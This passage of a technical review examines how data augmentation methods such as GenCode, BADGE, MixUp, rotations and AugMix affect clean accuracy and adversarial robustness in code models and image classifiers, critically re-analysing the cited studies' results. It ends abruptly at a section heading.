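Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found that data quality also matters for real photographs. They compared 36 published networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, testing them with masks, corruptions and changes of style instead of small pixel attacks. Ten times as much data was associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with a rate 13.4 points lower. The best network, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, was trained on a carefully curated collection, and networks trained on about 155 times as many images did not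 quite match it. Larger networks usually had larger datasets, and the networks differed in design and training method, so these figures are correlations and do not measure the effect of adding data to a given network.

### Which extra data help in theory

Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, study which properties of extra data matter, again using linear models. They train a regression on a mixture of real and generated examples and test it on real ones. If there are enough real examples relative to generated ones, the test error depends on the covariance of the generated examples but not on their average. The covariance describes how features vary, separately and together. For example, it does no harm if all the generated dogs are a little brighter than real dogs, but if they vary in colour and hardly in pose, the model learns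 too little about pose. If all the training examples are generated, a difference in averages also affects the test error.

Their formula can be applied to a case with five examples per feature, half of them generated, and random label noise of variance σ². If the generated features vary exactly as much as the real ones, the error beyond the noise is 0.25σ². If half the features vary 1.8 times as much and the other half only 0.2 times as much, the error is 0.30σ², about a fifth more, because too little variation in some features raises the error more than extra variation in others lowers it.

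Rezaei and colleagues then chose generated images for real networks so that their covariance matched that of the real images. Across several datasets, network designs and generators, this did as well as recent selection methods and often better. The tests are stronger evidence for the method than the theory is, because the theory treats each class separately and assumes that the same weights produce the labels of real and generated examples. The work concerns accuracy on ordinary test data, so it leaves open which generated images are best for adversarial training.

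Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, examine altered copies. They split the error into variance, which comes from the chance selection of training examples, and bias, which would remain on average over many training sets. For an alteration that keeps the label, the average squared loss over all variants of an example is

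$$(y - \theta^\top \mu)^2 + \theta^\top \Lambda\, \theta$$

where μ is the average of the altered features and Λ their covariance. Training on random variants is therefore the same as training on the average variant with a penalty on the weights of the features that the alteration changes.

The penalty adds bias if the right answer depends on those features. Suppose a single feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and the alteration adds noise with variance 0.25 without changing the label. Even with unlimited data, the fitted weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the clean error is 0.04 instead of zero. In the earlier example with three weights, the alteration changes the features in a direction that doesn't affect the output under the true weights, so the penalty on those weights is zero and the harm disappears with enough data.

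Morisset and colleagues found in simulations that, contrary to the usual expectation, stronger augmentation need not steadily raise bias when the model's features cannot express the true relationship exactly. It still lowered variance substantially, so it reduced the overall error over a wide range of settings. This case is probably the more relevant one because real networks rarely have exactly the right features.

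These linear models all have fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its features from the data, including the extra data. Linear regression also measures squared error, which can rise without lowering a classifier's accuracy, because a classifier can be somewhat off and still pick the right class. Raghunathan and colleagues assume labels without noise, and their guarantee for robust self-training assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs, which may be one reason it only partly held on CIFAR-10. Morisset and colleagues draw their alterations at random, independently of the model's current weights, so the penalty formula does not apply directly to adversarial training or worst-of-10, which choose alterations by the current model's loss.

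## Whether the selection rule matters

Gao and colleagues reported no clean accuracy for random choice, and *ActiveAugment* used only 100 unaltered test images per dataset, so neither clearly shows how the selection rule affects clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues test this more directly in their work on GenCode, where they train code models on variants from one fixed pool and change only the rule that picks them.

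### One pool of altered programs

GenCode's pool contains 18 refactorings, which keep the program working, and five text edits, which may break it. The refactorings rename variables, functions or arguments; insert code that can never run, such as a block under `if (1 == 0)`; repeat an assignment; or turn `range(10)` into `range(0, 10)`. The text edits replace words with synonyms, insert synonyms at random places, swap two statements, delete words, or translate each statement into French and back.

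On every pass through the training data, GenCode applies every alteration to every program and computes the loss of each variant under the current model. It then trains only on the highest-loss variants, selecting as many as there were original programs.

The 3,380 training programs yield a pool of up to 77,740 variants, and the selection rule keeps about one in 23. The published algorithm does not add the original programs to the pool, so the model trains almost entirely on altered code.

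Dong and colleagues first checked whether high-loss data is useful. They drew 100 random groups of variants, recorded the average loss of each group, trained a model on each and tested it on unaltered programs. Groups with higher average loss gave more accurate models. The correlation was clearest for a model at the start of training and weaker for one that had trained for 10 or 20 passes, perhaps because the model cannot learn the examples that still have a high loss by then. They ran this check on one small dataset with one model.

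The main experiments use three fairly small pretrained models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5) and two language models for code with 7 billion parameters each (StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder). The four tasks differ greatly in size.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCJ | Identify the programmer who wrote a program | 528 | 132 |
| Refactory | Decide whether a student's program has a bug | 3,380 | 423 |
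| Java250 | Identify which of 250 problems a program solves | 48,000 | 15,000 |
| BigCloneBench | Decide whether two programs do the same thing | 90,102 | 4,000 |

### GenCode against no augmentation and MixCode

The strongest earlier method in the comparison is MixCode (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which comes from the same group and adapts mixup to programs. On each pass, MixCode applies one random refactoring to every training program. It then blends the numerical representations of an original program and another program's refactored version, and blends their labels in the same proportion. If the proportion is 0.2 to 0.8 and the programs solve problems A and B, the model should give A a probability of 20% and B 80%. MixCode has no rule for picking useful variants, and it cannot handle BigCloneBench, where each input is a pair of programs.

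The next table shows the average results, in percent, for the three smaller models on the other three datasets. The attack success rate is the average for two variable-renaming attacks: MHM, which tries names at random, and ALERT, which looks for names a programmer might use.

| Training | Clean | Transformed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 95.55 | 90.35 | 38.25 |
| MixCode | 95.83 | 92.59 | 33.87 |
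| GenCode | 98.76 | 93.68 | 28.97 |

GenCode improved both clean accuracy and robustness over no augmentation in every combination of model and dataset, including BigCloneBench. MixCode achieved two-thirds of GenCode's gain in transformed accuracy but almost none of its gain in clean accuracy. With CodeT5, MixCode lowered clean accuracy on two of the three datasets. The results under attack were slightly less uniform, with MixCode having the lower attack success rate in 3 of 18 cases.

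The paper reports GenCode's attack success rates twice, once beside the older methods and once beside GenCode's own variants, and 7 of the 24 figures differ without explanation. In all 7, the second figure is more favourable to GenCode. For GraphCodeBERT on GCJ under ALERT, for example, the rate is 48.87% in the first set and 39.87% in the second. The table above uses the first, less favourable set.

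Dong and colleagues suggest that GenCode works because it separates the classes more widely in the model's internal representation. On Refactory, the average distance between buggy and correct programs was 8.78 with GenCode and 4.05 with MixCode, the smallest of all the methods. But MixCode had the second-highest accuracy on that dataset with the same model, so this distance doesn't predict accuracy well. Models trained with GenCode were also more confident on average in their correct answers (0.98 against 0.94 without augmentation on Refactory), which could make renaming a variable less likely to change their predictions.

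### Highest loss, random choice and lowest loss

Dong and colleagues tested what the highest-loss rule contributes by keeping the same pool and replacing the rule with random choice, then with a rule that keeps the lowest-loss variants. They did not attack the 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows percentages averaged over all four datasets.

| Rule | Clean, smaller models | Attack success rate, smaller models | Clean, 7-billion-parameter models |
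|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 95.93 | 32.19 | 98.46 |
| Lowest loss | 96.11 | 42.06 | 97.75 |
| Random | 97.88 | 26.73 | 98.66 |
| Highest loss (GenCode) | 98.86 | 22.78 | 99.34 |

For the smaller models, GenCode raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points, while random choice from the same pool raised it by 2.0. Against attacks, random choice achieved a little under 60% of GenCode's improvement. Choosing by loss helped in every case, but most of the gain came from the pool.

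Random choice had higher clean accuracy than every earlier method in the comparison, for all three smaller models and all four datasets. The paper goes too far in extending this to the larger models and to robustness. On GCJ, random choice lowered StarCoder2's accuracy from 98.91% to 96.81% and Qwen2.5-Coder's from 98.95% to 97.12%. MixCode had a lower attack success rate than random choice in 5 of 18 cases, although random choice had the lower average (32.3% against 33.9%).

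The lowest-loss rule shows the clearest trade-off in the study between clean accuracy and robustness. Compared with no augmentation, it raised clean accuracy in 7 of 12 cases for the smaller models but raised the attack success rate in 23 of 24. With CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, clean accuracy rose from 96.91% to 97.23%, while ALERT's success rate rose from 24.61% to 41.32%. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail, as in the first section, gives accuracy under attack of 73.1% before and 57.1% after. The variants this rule selects are mostly ones the model already classifies confidently. It is less clear why training on them makes a model so much easier to attack than training on the original programs, and the paper offers no explanation.

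### What goes into the pool

The result for random choice is surprising because the edits in the pool do badly on their own. In the same study, synonym replacement alone lowered CodeBERT's clean accuracy on GCJ from 90.96% to 70.66%, and random insertion lowered it to 59.91%. The task is to recognise who wrote a program, so replacing an author's words probably removes the best evidence of authorship. Random choice from a pool containing both edits gave 94.74%.

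Part of the difference may come from how often the data change. For the single alterations, Dong and colleagues altered every program once before training and reused the same copies on every pass, whereas GenCode and its variants rebuild the pool on every pass. But fresh copies alone don't seem to be enough. The baseline in the MixCode experiments by Dong and colleagues draws a new random refactoring on every pass, and it raised CodeBERT's clean accuracy on Java250 only from 96.37% to 96.46%, while random choice from GenCode's pool reached 98.24%. Training separately on fresh copies from a pool of only refactorings and a pool of only text edits would show whether mixing the two is responsible.

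An earlier and much larger study by Dong and colleagues shows that the single alterations are unreliable. They trained 4,560 models, using the same five text edits, two forms of mixup and several ways of applying the refactorings. The five edits, two pretrained models (CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT) and six datasets make 60 combinations, which compare with no augmentation as follows.

| Change | Combinations |
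|---|---|
| Higher clean accuracy, and both attacks succeed less often | 20 |
| Lower clean accuracy, and both attacks succeed more often | 18 |
| Trade-off between clean accuracy and resistance to both attacks | 10 |
| One attack succeeds more often and the other less often | 12 |

A text edit was therefore almost as likely to worsen a model in every respect as to improve it in every respect. The exception was swapping two statements, which raised clean accuracy in all 12 of its combinations and gave 7 of the 20 joint gains. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, but back-translation raised MHM's success rate against CodeBERT on Refactory from 35.21% to 63.63%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dong and colleagues found no text edit that was significantly better than no augmentation.

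The choice of augmentation method mattered more with less training data. With 1% of Java250, which is 480 programs, CodeBERT reached 49.62% clean accuracy without augmentation. Random refactoring lowered this to 34.59% and random insertion to 27.03%, while SenMixup, which blends the model's internal representations of two programs, raised it to 55.26%. Nobody has reported how GenCode does with so little data. Its selection rule would depend on losses from a poorly trained model, so its advantage over random choice might disappear.

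A smaller experiment in the MixCode paper shows why a full pool of refactorings can be better than only those that give the highest clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues ran MixCode with each of the 18 refactorings alone, ranked them by clean accuracy, and then trained separately on the top nine and the bottom nine. On Java250 they used a simple network whose only input is how often each operator and keyword occurs in a program.

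| Refactorings used | Clean | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.66 | 40.21 |
| Adding an unused argument only | 87.24 | 42.72 |
| Nine with the highest clean accuracy | 86.34 | 43.50 |
| Nine with the lowest clean accuracy | 82.63 | 78.19 |
| All 18 | 82.32 | 78.17 |

The top nine refactorings in the ranking include most of the renamings. Renaming a function changes no operator or keyword, so this network's input stays the same. The bottom nine include all five refactorings that insert code that never runs, which adds operators and keywords. The transformed test set contains programs with such code, and a network that has never trained on them does badly there. A rule that selects refactorings by clean accuracy would therefore discard the ones the network needs to do well on that test set.

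By the definition used here, this is a difference in ranking rather than the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Dong and colleagues describe, because training with either half of the refactorings beat training without augmentation on both tests, on all four of their datasets. The pattern also depends on the model and the data. On two bug-detection datasets, with a network that reads programs as graphs, the nine refactorings with the highest clean accuracy also had the higher transformed accuracy.

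### LIME, influence functions and BADGE

The loss is the simplest way to score a variant. Dong and colleagues also tried three others, keeping the pool the same.

LIME explains single predictions. It fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near one input, and the simple model shows which parts of the input drive the prediction. Such an explanation does not rank training examples by itself. The GenCode paper briefly mentions that LIME can identify influential examples but does not describe how the explanations become scores.

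Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example would change if a training example counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the formula

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The two gradients describe how each example's loss changes with the weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The larger *H* is, the more a change in the weights raises that average loss. Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradients are 0.5 for the test example and 0.4 for the training example, and *H* is 2. The influence is −0.5 × 0.4 / 2 = −0.1, so counting the training example more heavily in training lowers the test loss. Removing it from a set of 1,000 would raise the test loss by about 0.0001.

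GenCode calls its score an "influence score", but it is just the loss. An example with a high loss usually has a large gradient, so training on it changes the weights a lot. Whether that change helps depends on its direction, which only the full formula takes into account. Koh and Liang show this with a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left *H* out of the formula, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them did harm.

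The formula is exact only for very small changes in weight, and it assumes that the loss is convex and that training has reached its minimum. Koh and Liang found that it still gives useful information about neural networks. They avoid computing *H* in full, which would take far too long for a network with millions of parameters.

BADGE is an active-learning rule that *ActiveAugment* also tried. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, designed it to pick examples that are both uncertain and different from each other. Because it has no labels yet, it treats the model's own prediction as correct and computes the gradient of the loss for the last layer of the network. The squared length of this gradient is

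$$\|g_x\|^2 = \Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_{\hat y}\Big)\,\|z(x)\|^2$$

where the *p* are the predicted probabilities, *ŷ* is the predicted class and *z(x)* is the input to the last layer. With two classes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bracket is 0.02, and with 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.32. The uncertain example's gradient is thus four times as long, if *z(x)* has the same length.

BADGE then picks examples one at a time. The chance of picking an example is proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already picked. An example with a long gradient is likely to be far from the others, and a near-copy of one already picked has almost no chance of selection. Picking by highest loss does not guard against near-copies, so GenCode may fill the training set with many similar variants of one hard program.

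The two rules also treat confident mistakes differently. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 and a wrong class 0.95, the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, so GenCode ranks the variant near the top. The bracket in BADGE's formula is only 0.005 because the model looks certain, and BADGE probably won't select the variant. Training on a confident mistake helps if the label is right but hurts if the alteration has made the label wrong, so BADGE is safer in a pool with many wrong labels. Every variant inherits a label from its original, so one could compute BADGE's gradient from that label, but BADGE would then lose this protection.

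### Is GenCode better for accuracy and BADGE for robustness?

Dong and colleagues conclude that GenCode improves accuracy more, while BADGE improves robustness more. They measured robustness as transformed accuracy and ran no attacks in this comparison. The table averages their results over all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. They do not report transformed accuracy for random choice.

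| Rule | Clean | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.94 | 91.72 |
| LIME | 97.90 | 93.17 |
| Random | 98.19 | not reported |
| Influence functions | 98.60 | 93.49 |
| BADGE | 98.86 | 93.88 |
| Highest loss (GenCode) | 99.05 | 93.83 |

LIME, though more elaborate than random choice, was worse on average. Influence functions had the highest clean accuracy in four combinations, all on GCJ and Refactory, the two smallest datasets.

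The evidence that BADGE gives better robustness than GenCode is very weak. BADGE had higher transformed accuracy in 11 of 20 combinations, and its average lead over all 20 was 0.04 points. Twenty coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about four times in five. BADGE's lead was greater than the larger of the two reported standard deviations in only three combinations. Those leads were 0.21, 0.23 and 0.27 points, each equal to about one program or less on test sets of 423 and 132 programs.

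GenCode's advantage in clean accuracy is larger but uneven. It beat BADGE in 13 combinations, tied in one and trailed in six, with an average lead of 0.19 points. Four combinations, three of them with GraphCodeBERT, account for almost 90% of the total lead. GenCode led by 0.68 to 1.05 points in these, well beyond the reported spread, and by an average of 0.03 points in the other 16. BADGE seems to do worse with GraphCodeBERT, for unclear reasons, and otherwise the two rules are practically equal.

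The reported standard deviations are also doubtful. GCJ has 132 test programs, so the accuracy of one training run can only change in steps of 0.76 points. If even one of five runs differs from the others, the standard deviation is at least 0.30, yet the study reports values as low as 0.01 on GCJ. Either the researchers computed accuracy in some other way, or these figures do not measure the spread between runs. If the true spread is larger, even fewer of the differences between the rules are meaningful.

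The paper's significance tests don't show whether the selection rule matters, because they compare GenCode with the older methods. For the comparison with no augmentation, the p-value is about two in a million. That is the smallest value possible with 20 pairs, and it would be the same if GenCode had led by only 0.01 points in every pair.

GenCode and BADGE each beat no augmentation on both tests in all 20 combinations. Even if the difference between them were real, it would only affect which ranks higher, so someone choosing between them could reasonably pick the more convenient one.

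### Larger models

The 7-billion-parameter models gained less than one percentage point on average in both clean and transformed accuracy. Clean accuracy probably rose so little because it was already high. StarCoder2 scored 98.91% on GCJ without augmentation, or between one and two errors in 132 programs, and 98.93% with GenCode. The effect is still large as a share of the remaining errors: GenCode removed 57% of the larger models' errors on unaltered programs, compared with 72% for the smaller models.

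This ceiling does not explain the results on altered programs, where the larger models got 6.8% wrong without augmentation and so had room to improve. GenCode removed only 13% of the larger models' errors, compared with 31% of the smaller models'. On Java250, CodeT5 reached 95.06% transformed accuracy with GenCode and StarCoder2 only 93.03%, although StarCoder2 had been ahead without augmentation. Dong and colleagues attribute this to augmentation generally helping less as models grow. The larger models also trained for at most 20 passes instead of 50, so they saw less of the altered data.

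Other results suggest that models of this size can gain more. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) tested models that write code, where success rates leave more room for improvement. Training partly on altered inputs reduced the relative performance loss on altered test inputs by up to 20 percentage points, for example in CodeLlama-7B. On unaltered inputs, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by less than 5 points. GenCode had no such trade-off. The trade-off here depended only on the share of altered data, not on picking hard variants.

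The smaller models are still worth improving because they do much of the routine work of finding duplicate code and ranking search results. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) found that four such models consistently lose accuracy on Java250 and other datasets when programs are rewritten without changing what they do. The paper adds a simple stage of pretraining that teaches the models to represent equivalent programs alike. This made them more robust on tasks that compare or classify code, while accuracy on standard tests stayed the same or rose.

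### The cost of choosing

GenCode needed more computing time than any other method in the comparison. On Java250, it must score up to 1.1 million variants on each pass to pick 48,000. Computing a loss takes perhaps a third as long as a full training step, so scoring would take several times as long as training. Random choice needs no scores and could generate only the variants it uses.

BADGE would be even slower if applied to the whole pool, because it updates every candidate's distance after each pick. On Java250 that comes to about 53 billion distance calculations per pass. Picking within small batches would avoid most of them. Dong and colleagues consider random deletion the best compromise between performance and time among the methods they timed. The study doesn't compare the highest-loss rule with random choice at equal computing time, such as by training longer on random variants.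 The extra training might well shrink the remaining gap of about one point in clean accuracy for the smaller models.

### Training on the alterations in the test

Each program in the transformed test set has undergone one of 18 refactorings, and the training pool contains the same 18. A model trained with GenCode has therefore seen every kind of change in the test. For fairness, Dong and colleagues left plain refactoring out of the comparison on transformed accuracy. They also left that measure out of the loss comparison, because random choice might score artificially well on it. But the highest-loss rule, BADGE and MixCode all draw on the same pool, so the 2.9 points of transformed accuracy that the smaller models gained with GenCode probably overestimate the gain in general robustness. The results also can't show how much of the 2.9 points came from the rule and how much from the pool.

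The attack results are better evidence, because the attacks search for variable names that make the particular model fail. But the attacks also only rename variables, which is one of the 18 refactorings used in training. This overlap does not affect clean accuracy, and it should matter little for the comparison between GenCode and BADGE, since both used the same refactorings.

The overlap inflates the scores by an uncertain amount, but *Auto-SPT* (2025) suggests it could be large. That study trained CodeBERT to detect duplicate code, using programs altered by one set of transformations, and then tested it on several sets. Training on an existing implementation of four transformations helped most against that same implementation, and only a little against a stronger implementation of the same four or against 20 new transformations. Training on the stronger implementation helped against both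 versions of the four, but only slightly against the 20 new ones.

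## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others

The duplicate-code detectors in *Auto-SPT* became slightly more robust to new transformations, but training that makes image models more robust to one kind of change sometimes makes them less robust to another. The same method can then improve both clean accuracy and robustness on one altered test set and show a trade-off between them on another, so researchers who run only one of the tests will miss the other result.

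### Thirty methods on vein images

*AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured several kinds of robustness on the same networks. The task is vein recognition, which means identifying a person from an infrared picture of the veins in a palm or finger. The study compared 30 training methods on three palm and two finger datasets, with seven network designs. The datasets are small, with 1,476 to 12,000 images each, which makes augmentation attractive. Some methods alter one image at a time, some blend several images, and some change only the labels. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give the correct person a little less than 100% probability and to spread the rest evenly over everyone else.

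The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet18, a common network, on the palm dataset TJU600. The corrupted test images have mild disturbances such as noise or motion blur. The attack takes ten steps and may change each pixel by at most 0.2 of 255 brightness levels. This limit is a fortieth of the usual one on CIFAR-10 because vein patterns have little contrast.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
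|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 85.55 | 76.99 | 30.45 |
| Rotation | 82.75 | 72.36 | 18.77 |
| MixUp | 93.90 | 88.72 | 4.87 |
| CutMix | 92.97 | 83.12 | 28.13 |
| TrivialAugment | 89.23 | 82.67 | 42.12 |
| Label smoothing | 94.88 | 89.53 | 70.37 |

MixUp improves both clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, but it can severely reduce accuracy under attack, depending on the network. Li, Fu and colleagues ran attacks on two datasets, covering 14 combinations of network and dataset. MixUp raised clean accuracy in all 14, but lowered accuracy under attack in 8 and raised it in 6. On one of the two, a palm dataset, MixUp raised a vision transformer's accuracy under attack from 46.40% to 72.56% but lowered a different transformer's from 30.36% to 2.80%.

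Li, Fu and colleagues suggest that MixUp's blended labels blur the boundaries between classes and give the attack more to exploit. But softened labels alone can't be the cause, because label smoothing also uses them and had the best result under attack. That result needs some caution too, because the ten-step attack follows the slope of the loss, which label smoothing changes, and the researchers didn't run a stronger attack that might have found errors the first one missed.

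They conclude that no method does well on every measure, and that label smoothing is weak on calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Many of the mixing methods, which they describe as overconfident, seem more likely to be underconfident. On another palm dataset, the MixUp network was right 95% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 5 points of the average 31-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

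The effect on clean accuracy also varied by dataset. On the finger dataset SDUMLA-HMT, MixUp lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy from 84.51% to 79.87%, while rotation raised it to 91.19%. Rotation helped five of the seven networks on this dataset, although the paper concludes that rotations and shifts hurt on all datasets. Fingers in SDUMLA-HMT vary a lot in position and orientation, so rotated training images probably resemble its test images, as they do on SVHN, where house numbers can be tilted.

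### MixUp and generated images used alone

Eghbal-zadeh, Koutini and colleagues (2020) had already found MixUp weak under attack in *Adversarial Robustness in Data Augmentation*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with MixUp, with classical alterations such as flips, rotations, crops and colour changes, or with images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. All three raised clean accuracy. Classical alterations also raised accuracy under attack, but MixUp and GAN images lowered it in most cases, and the harm grew with their share of the training data. Under longer attacks of 100 steps, networks trained with GAN images came closer to those trained with classical alterations, and those trained with MixUp remained the most vulnerable.

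To look for a reason, the researchers drew 1,000 random points at a fixed distance around an image and counted how many received the same prediction as the image. With MixUp, predictions were the most stable around training images but the least stable around test images, so the stability around training images did not carry over to new ones.

In Gowal and colleagues' work, generated images instead raised adversarial accuracy by several points. Adversarial training attacked the generated images too, so the networks learned to resist attacks on them. The generators were also much better, with an FID of 3.15 for the diffusion model compared with about 18 and 20 for the GANs.

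A larger study, *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024), tested five newer methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each alone and combined with classical alterations. It varied the share of augmented images in ten steps. Used alone, MixUp, CutMix and a version of MixUp that blends internal representations made networks much easier to attack. CutMix and the MixUp variant raised clean accuracy considerably in exchange, while MixUp itself lowered it slightly. When combined with classical alterations, all five methods beat training without augmentation on both clean accuracy and robustness.

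That joint gain comes mostly from the classical alterations, which raised robustness more on their own than in combination with MixUp or CutMix. Most people would start from a network that already trains on flips and rotations, and adding MixUp to that training seems to lower robustness to attacks, even though the combination looks like a joint gain over a network trained without augmentation.

### Rotations against small pixel changes

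Training on hard rotations lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but *Can we have it all?* (NeurIPS 2021) argues, with a proof and experiments, that adding it to adversarial training does not produce a network that resists both kinds of change.

The proof extends the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong feature, which agrees with the label *y* with probability *p*, and its *d* weak ones. Here each weak feature also has a fixed sign *c*, either +1 or −1, which sets the direction in which it leans:

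$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{2c_t\,y}{\sqrt d},\, 1\right)$$

A rotation shifts the weak features cyclically by some number of places and leaves the strong one unchanged. The best classifier for unrotated inputs multiplies each weak feature by its assigned sign, adds the results, and is right at least 97% of the time. After a rotation, the signs no longer match the features, and for some sign patterns this classifier is right at most 85% of the time. A classifier fitted to the rotated inputs would again reach 97%.

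The attacker can move each weak feature by up to 4/√*d*, which is enough to reverse its lean. The theorem limits what a classifier can do on randomly rotated inputs:

$$\text{accuracy on rotated inputs} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{adversarial accuracy}\big)$$

With *p* = 0.6, a classifier with 50% adversarial accuracy gets at most 75% of rotated inputs right, and one with 60% adversarial accuracy gets at most 60% right. A rotation only rearranges the weak features, so the argument of Tsipras and colleagues applies to each rotated version separately. Averaging over the rotations gives the bound.

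The result has the same weakness as theirs, since the attack is strong enough to change the best answer. An attack of this size can also imitate a rotation, by shifting each weak feature's average to what it would be after the rotation. On photographs, a change of eight brightness levels per pixel cannot imitate a 30-degree rotation, so the model fits real images poorly in this respect. A tighter version of the theorem suggests that near-perfect adversarial accuracy would reduce accuracy under large rotations to chance, but only if *p* is close to one half. No classifier in this problem can have an adversarial accuracy above *p*, so near-perfect adversarial accuracy is impossible in that case.

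The experiments are better evidence. The researchers trained networks on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and rotated the images over wider and wider ranges, up to 180 degrees either way. The wider the range a network had learned, the more easily small adversarial changes to pixels altered its predictions. This also happened with networks designed to treat rotated images alike. When the researchers trained a network first on shifted images and then adversarially, it lost the robustness to shifts it had gained.

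One experiment measured all three accuracies after adding rotations of up to 180 degrees to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with the following results. The column headings are in a different order from the paper's because the figures only make sense this way.

| Adversarial training | Clean | Rotated | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rotations | 79.60 | 32.51 | 45.05 |
| With rotations | 54.29 | 53.92 | 33.11 |

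Training with rotations improved accuracy on rotated images but lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A 100-step attack gives nearly the same results as the ten-step attack shown here. Clean accuracy fell by more than accuracy under attack did. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified roughly 57% correctly under attack when training left out rotations, and 61% when training included them. Most of the loss under attack therefore looks like a general loss of accuracy, perhaps because the network was too small to learn upside-down animals and attacked images together. The paper's main plots measure how often predictions change instead of how often they are right. The researchers justify this as a close substitute when clean accuracy is high, but it is not high here.

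### Noise, blur and weather

The usual test for everyday disturbances is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test images at five strengths each. They include noise, blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as heavy image compression. If *E* is the error rate for corruption *c* at strength *s*, the average error is

$$\text{corruption error} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\;\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}$$

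AugMix, the blending method behind AugMax, is one of the standard methods for lowering this error. It also has a consistency loss, which some later methods adapt. The network predicts class probabilities for the original and for two altered versions, *M* is the average of the three predictions, and the loss measures how far each is from *M*:

$$\text{consistency loss} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_3\|M]\big)$$

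KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With two classes, if the network gives the correct class probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, the loss is 0.02. If the probabilities are 90%, 80% and 10%, the loss is 0.29.

PixMix, a later method, repeatedly blends the image with other pictures, such as fractals. Yoo and Yoon (*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, 2025) compared both with RandAugment, which applies random alterations, and with DeepAugment and StyleAugment, which use a second network to restyle the image. The table shows error in percent, so lower is better. The attack can make only a limited total change across all pixels. OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, and the test uses a style absent from training.

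| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation method | 30.54 | 77.67 | 74.58 | 57.89 | 31.8 |
| AugMix | 15.24 | 70.68 | 63.47 | 61.12 | 31.5 |
| PixMix | 10.57 | 65.24 | 61.51 | 63.57 | 36.3 |
| RandAugment | 19.65 | 76.30 | 66.95 | 58.86 | 32.6 |
| DeepAugment | 31.92 | 91.07 | 62.51 | 52.91 | 55.3 |
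| StyleAugment | 30.50 | 91.13 | 79.31 | 83.50 | 35.5 |

On CIFAR-10, PixMix was best against both corruption and attacks, though every method failed on more than 98% of images under an attack that limits the change to each pixel separately. On Tiny ImageNet, PixMix again had the lowest corruption error but was more vulnerable to attacks than the plain network. It also did worse than the plain network on the new style in OfficeHome. AugMix did about as well as the plain network on OfficeHome and better on corrupted images.

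The comparison doesn't include clean accuracy, so we can't tell which of these gains on corrupted images came with gains on clean images. AugMax, at least, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on ImageNet.

Adversarial training shows the opposite pattern. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) trained a finished ImageNet network for ten more passes on attacked images. Accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 5.94% to 29.68%, but clean accuracy fell from 79.13% to 67.82% and average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 41.94% to 28.59%. Adversarial training would therefore have been a poor way to protect this network against corruptions such as bad weather.

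A few methods try to combine data augmentation with adversarial training. RobustAugMix replaces one of the altered versions in AugMix's consistency loss with an attacked image, which keeps clean accuracy high but gives up some adversarial accuracy. RTDA, introduced in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025), therefore also computes the main classification loss on the attacked image instead of the original. The paper reports that, compared with six other methods on mammograms, chest X-rays and ultrasound images, RTDA was the most robust to attacks and also handled changes in contrast better, while clean accuracy stayed high.

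### The flat-minima account

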